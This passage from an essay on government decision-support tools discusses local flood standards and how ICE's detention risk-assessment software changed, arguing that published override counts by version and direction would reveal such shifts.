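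Local governments have this kind of authority over flood standards, because the federal standard is only a minimum. In 2018, after Hurricane Harvey, Houston's council voted that new buildings in the city's floodplains must stand two feet above the level of the 0.2% annual-chance flood, well above what FEMA requires. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina has made the future-conditions floodplain binding in its building rules. An inspector in either place doesn't need to argue that FEMA's map is wrong about a particular house. The councils made the decision once, in public, and residents who dislike the cost can vote them out.

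An assumption-level override can also be unwise or unfair. The ICE offices that refused bond to everyone with a drunk-driving charge overrode the program's scoring as a whole, but through a local practice that the people affected could not see. Legislatures can also try to take away the power to override assumptions, as North Carolina's Senate did to counties in its 2012 sea-level bill.

### Records that would have shown the change

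Agencies that track overrides often report a single rate, which can be misleading. In an invented example, the old and new versions of a detention program each assess 1,000 people, and under both, supervisors release 30% of those referred to them.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 50 | 0 |
| Referred to a supervisor | 250 | 83 |
| Recommended for detention | 700 | 917 |
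| Overrides that detained someone | 30 | 0 |
| Overrides that released someone | 5 | 25 |
| Overrides as a share of recommendations | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| People released | 100 | 50 |

With the new version, overrides that detain people fall to zero because the program no longer recommends release, while overrides that release people increase fivefold. The overall override rate still falls, so a manager who sees only that rate would conclude that the new version is better.

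The real figures from New York had a similar pattern. Koulish and Evans found that the override rate for people the program rated a low danger rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped quickly in June with the new version. The rise was a sign that officers were already following a stricter policy than the program's. The sudden fall would have led anyone watching the rate to ask what had changed in the software.

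To make this visible, an agency would need to publish five counts for each software version, by month and by office:

- how often the program made each recommendation
- how often officers overrode it, in each direction
- how often supervisors reversed the officers, in each direction
- what supervisors decided in the cases referred to them
- how many people in each risk category the agency finally released.

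The third count would have shown Hausman's finding that supervisors were blocking more releases. The fourth matters because an agency can reduce its override rate by referring more cases, as ICE did for some groups in 2014. None of these counts identifies anyone if the groups are large enough.

ICE would not have had to collect anything new, because its database already recorded the version of the program used in each case, the recommendation and the final decision. In 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union requested the recommendation in each case and whether the officer and the supervisor had agreed with it, but had to sue to get the data.

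Even complete records can show only whether a tool's users disagreed with it. The New York office overrode the program less than 1% of the time after 2017, but an excellent tool could also have a rate that low. To judge the program's quality, an outsider would have to compare the decisions with the program's own risk ratings, or with the decisions of immigration judges, who released on bond about 40% of the detainees whose cases they heard, according to the lawsuit.
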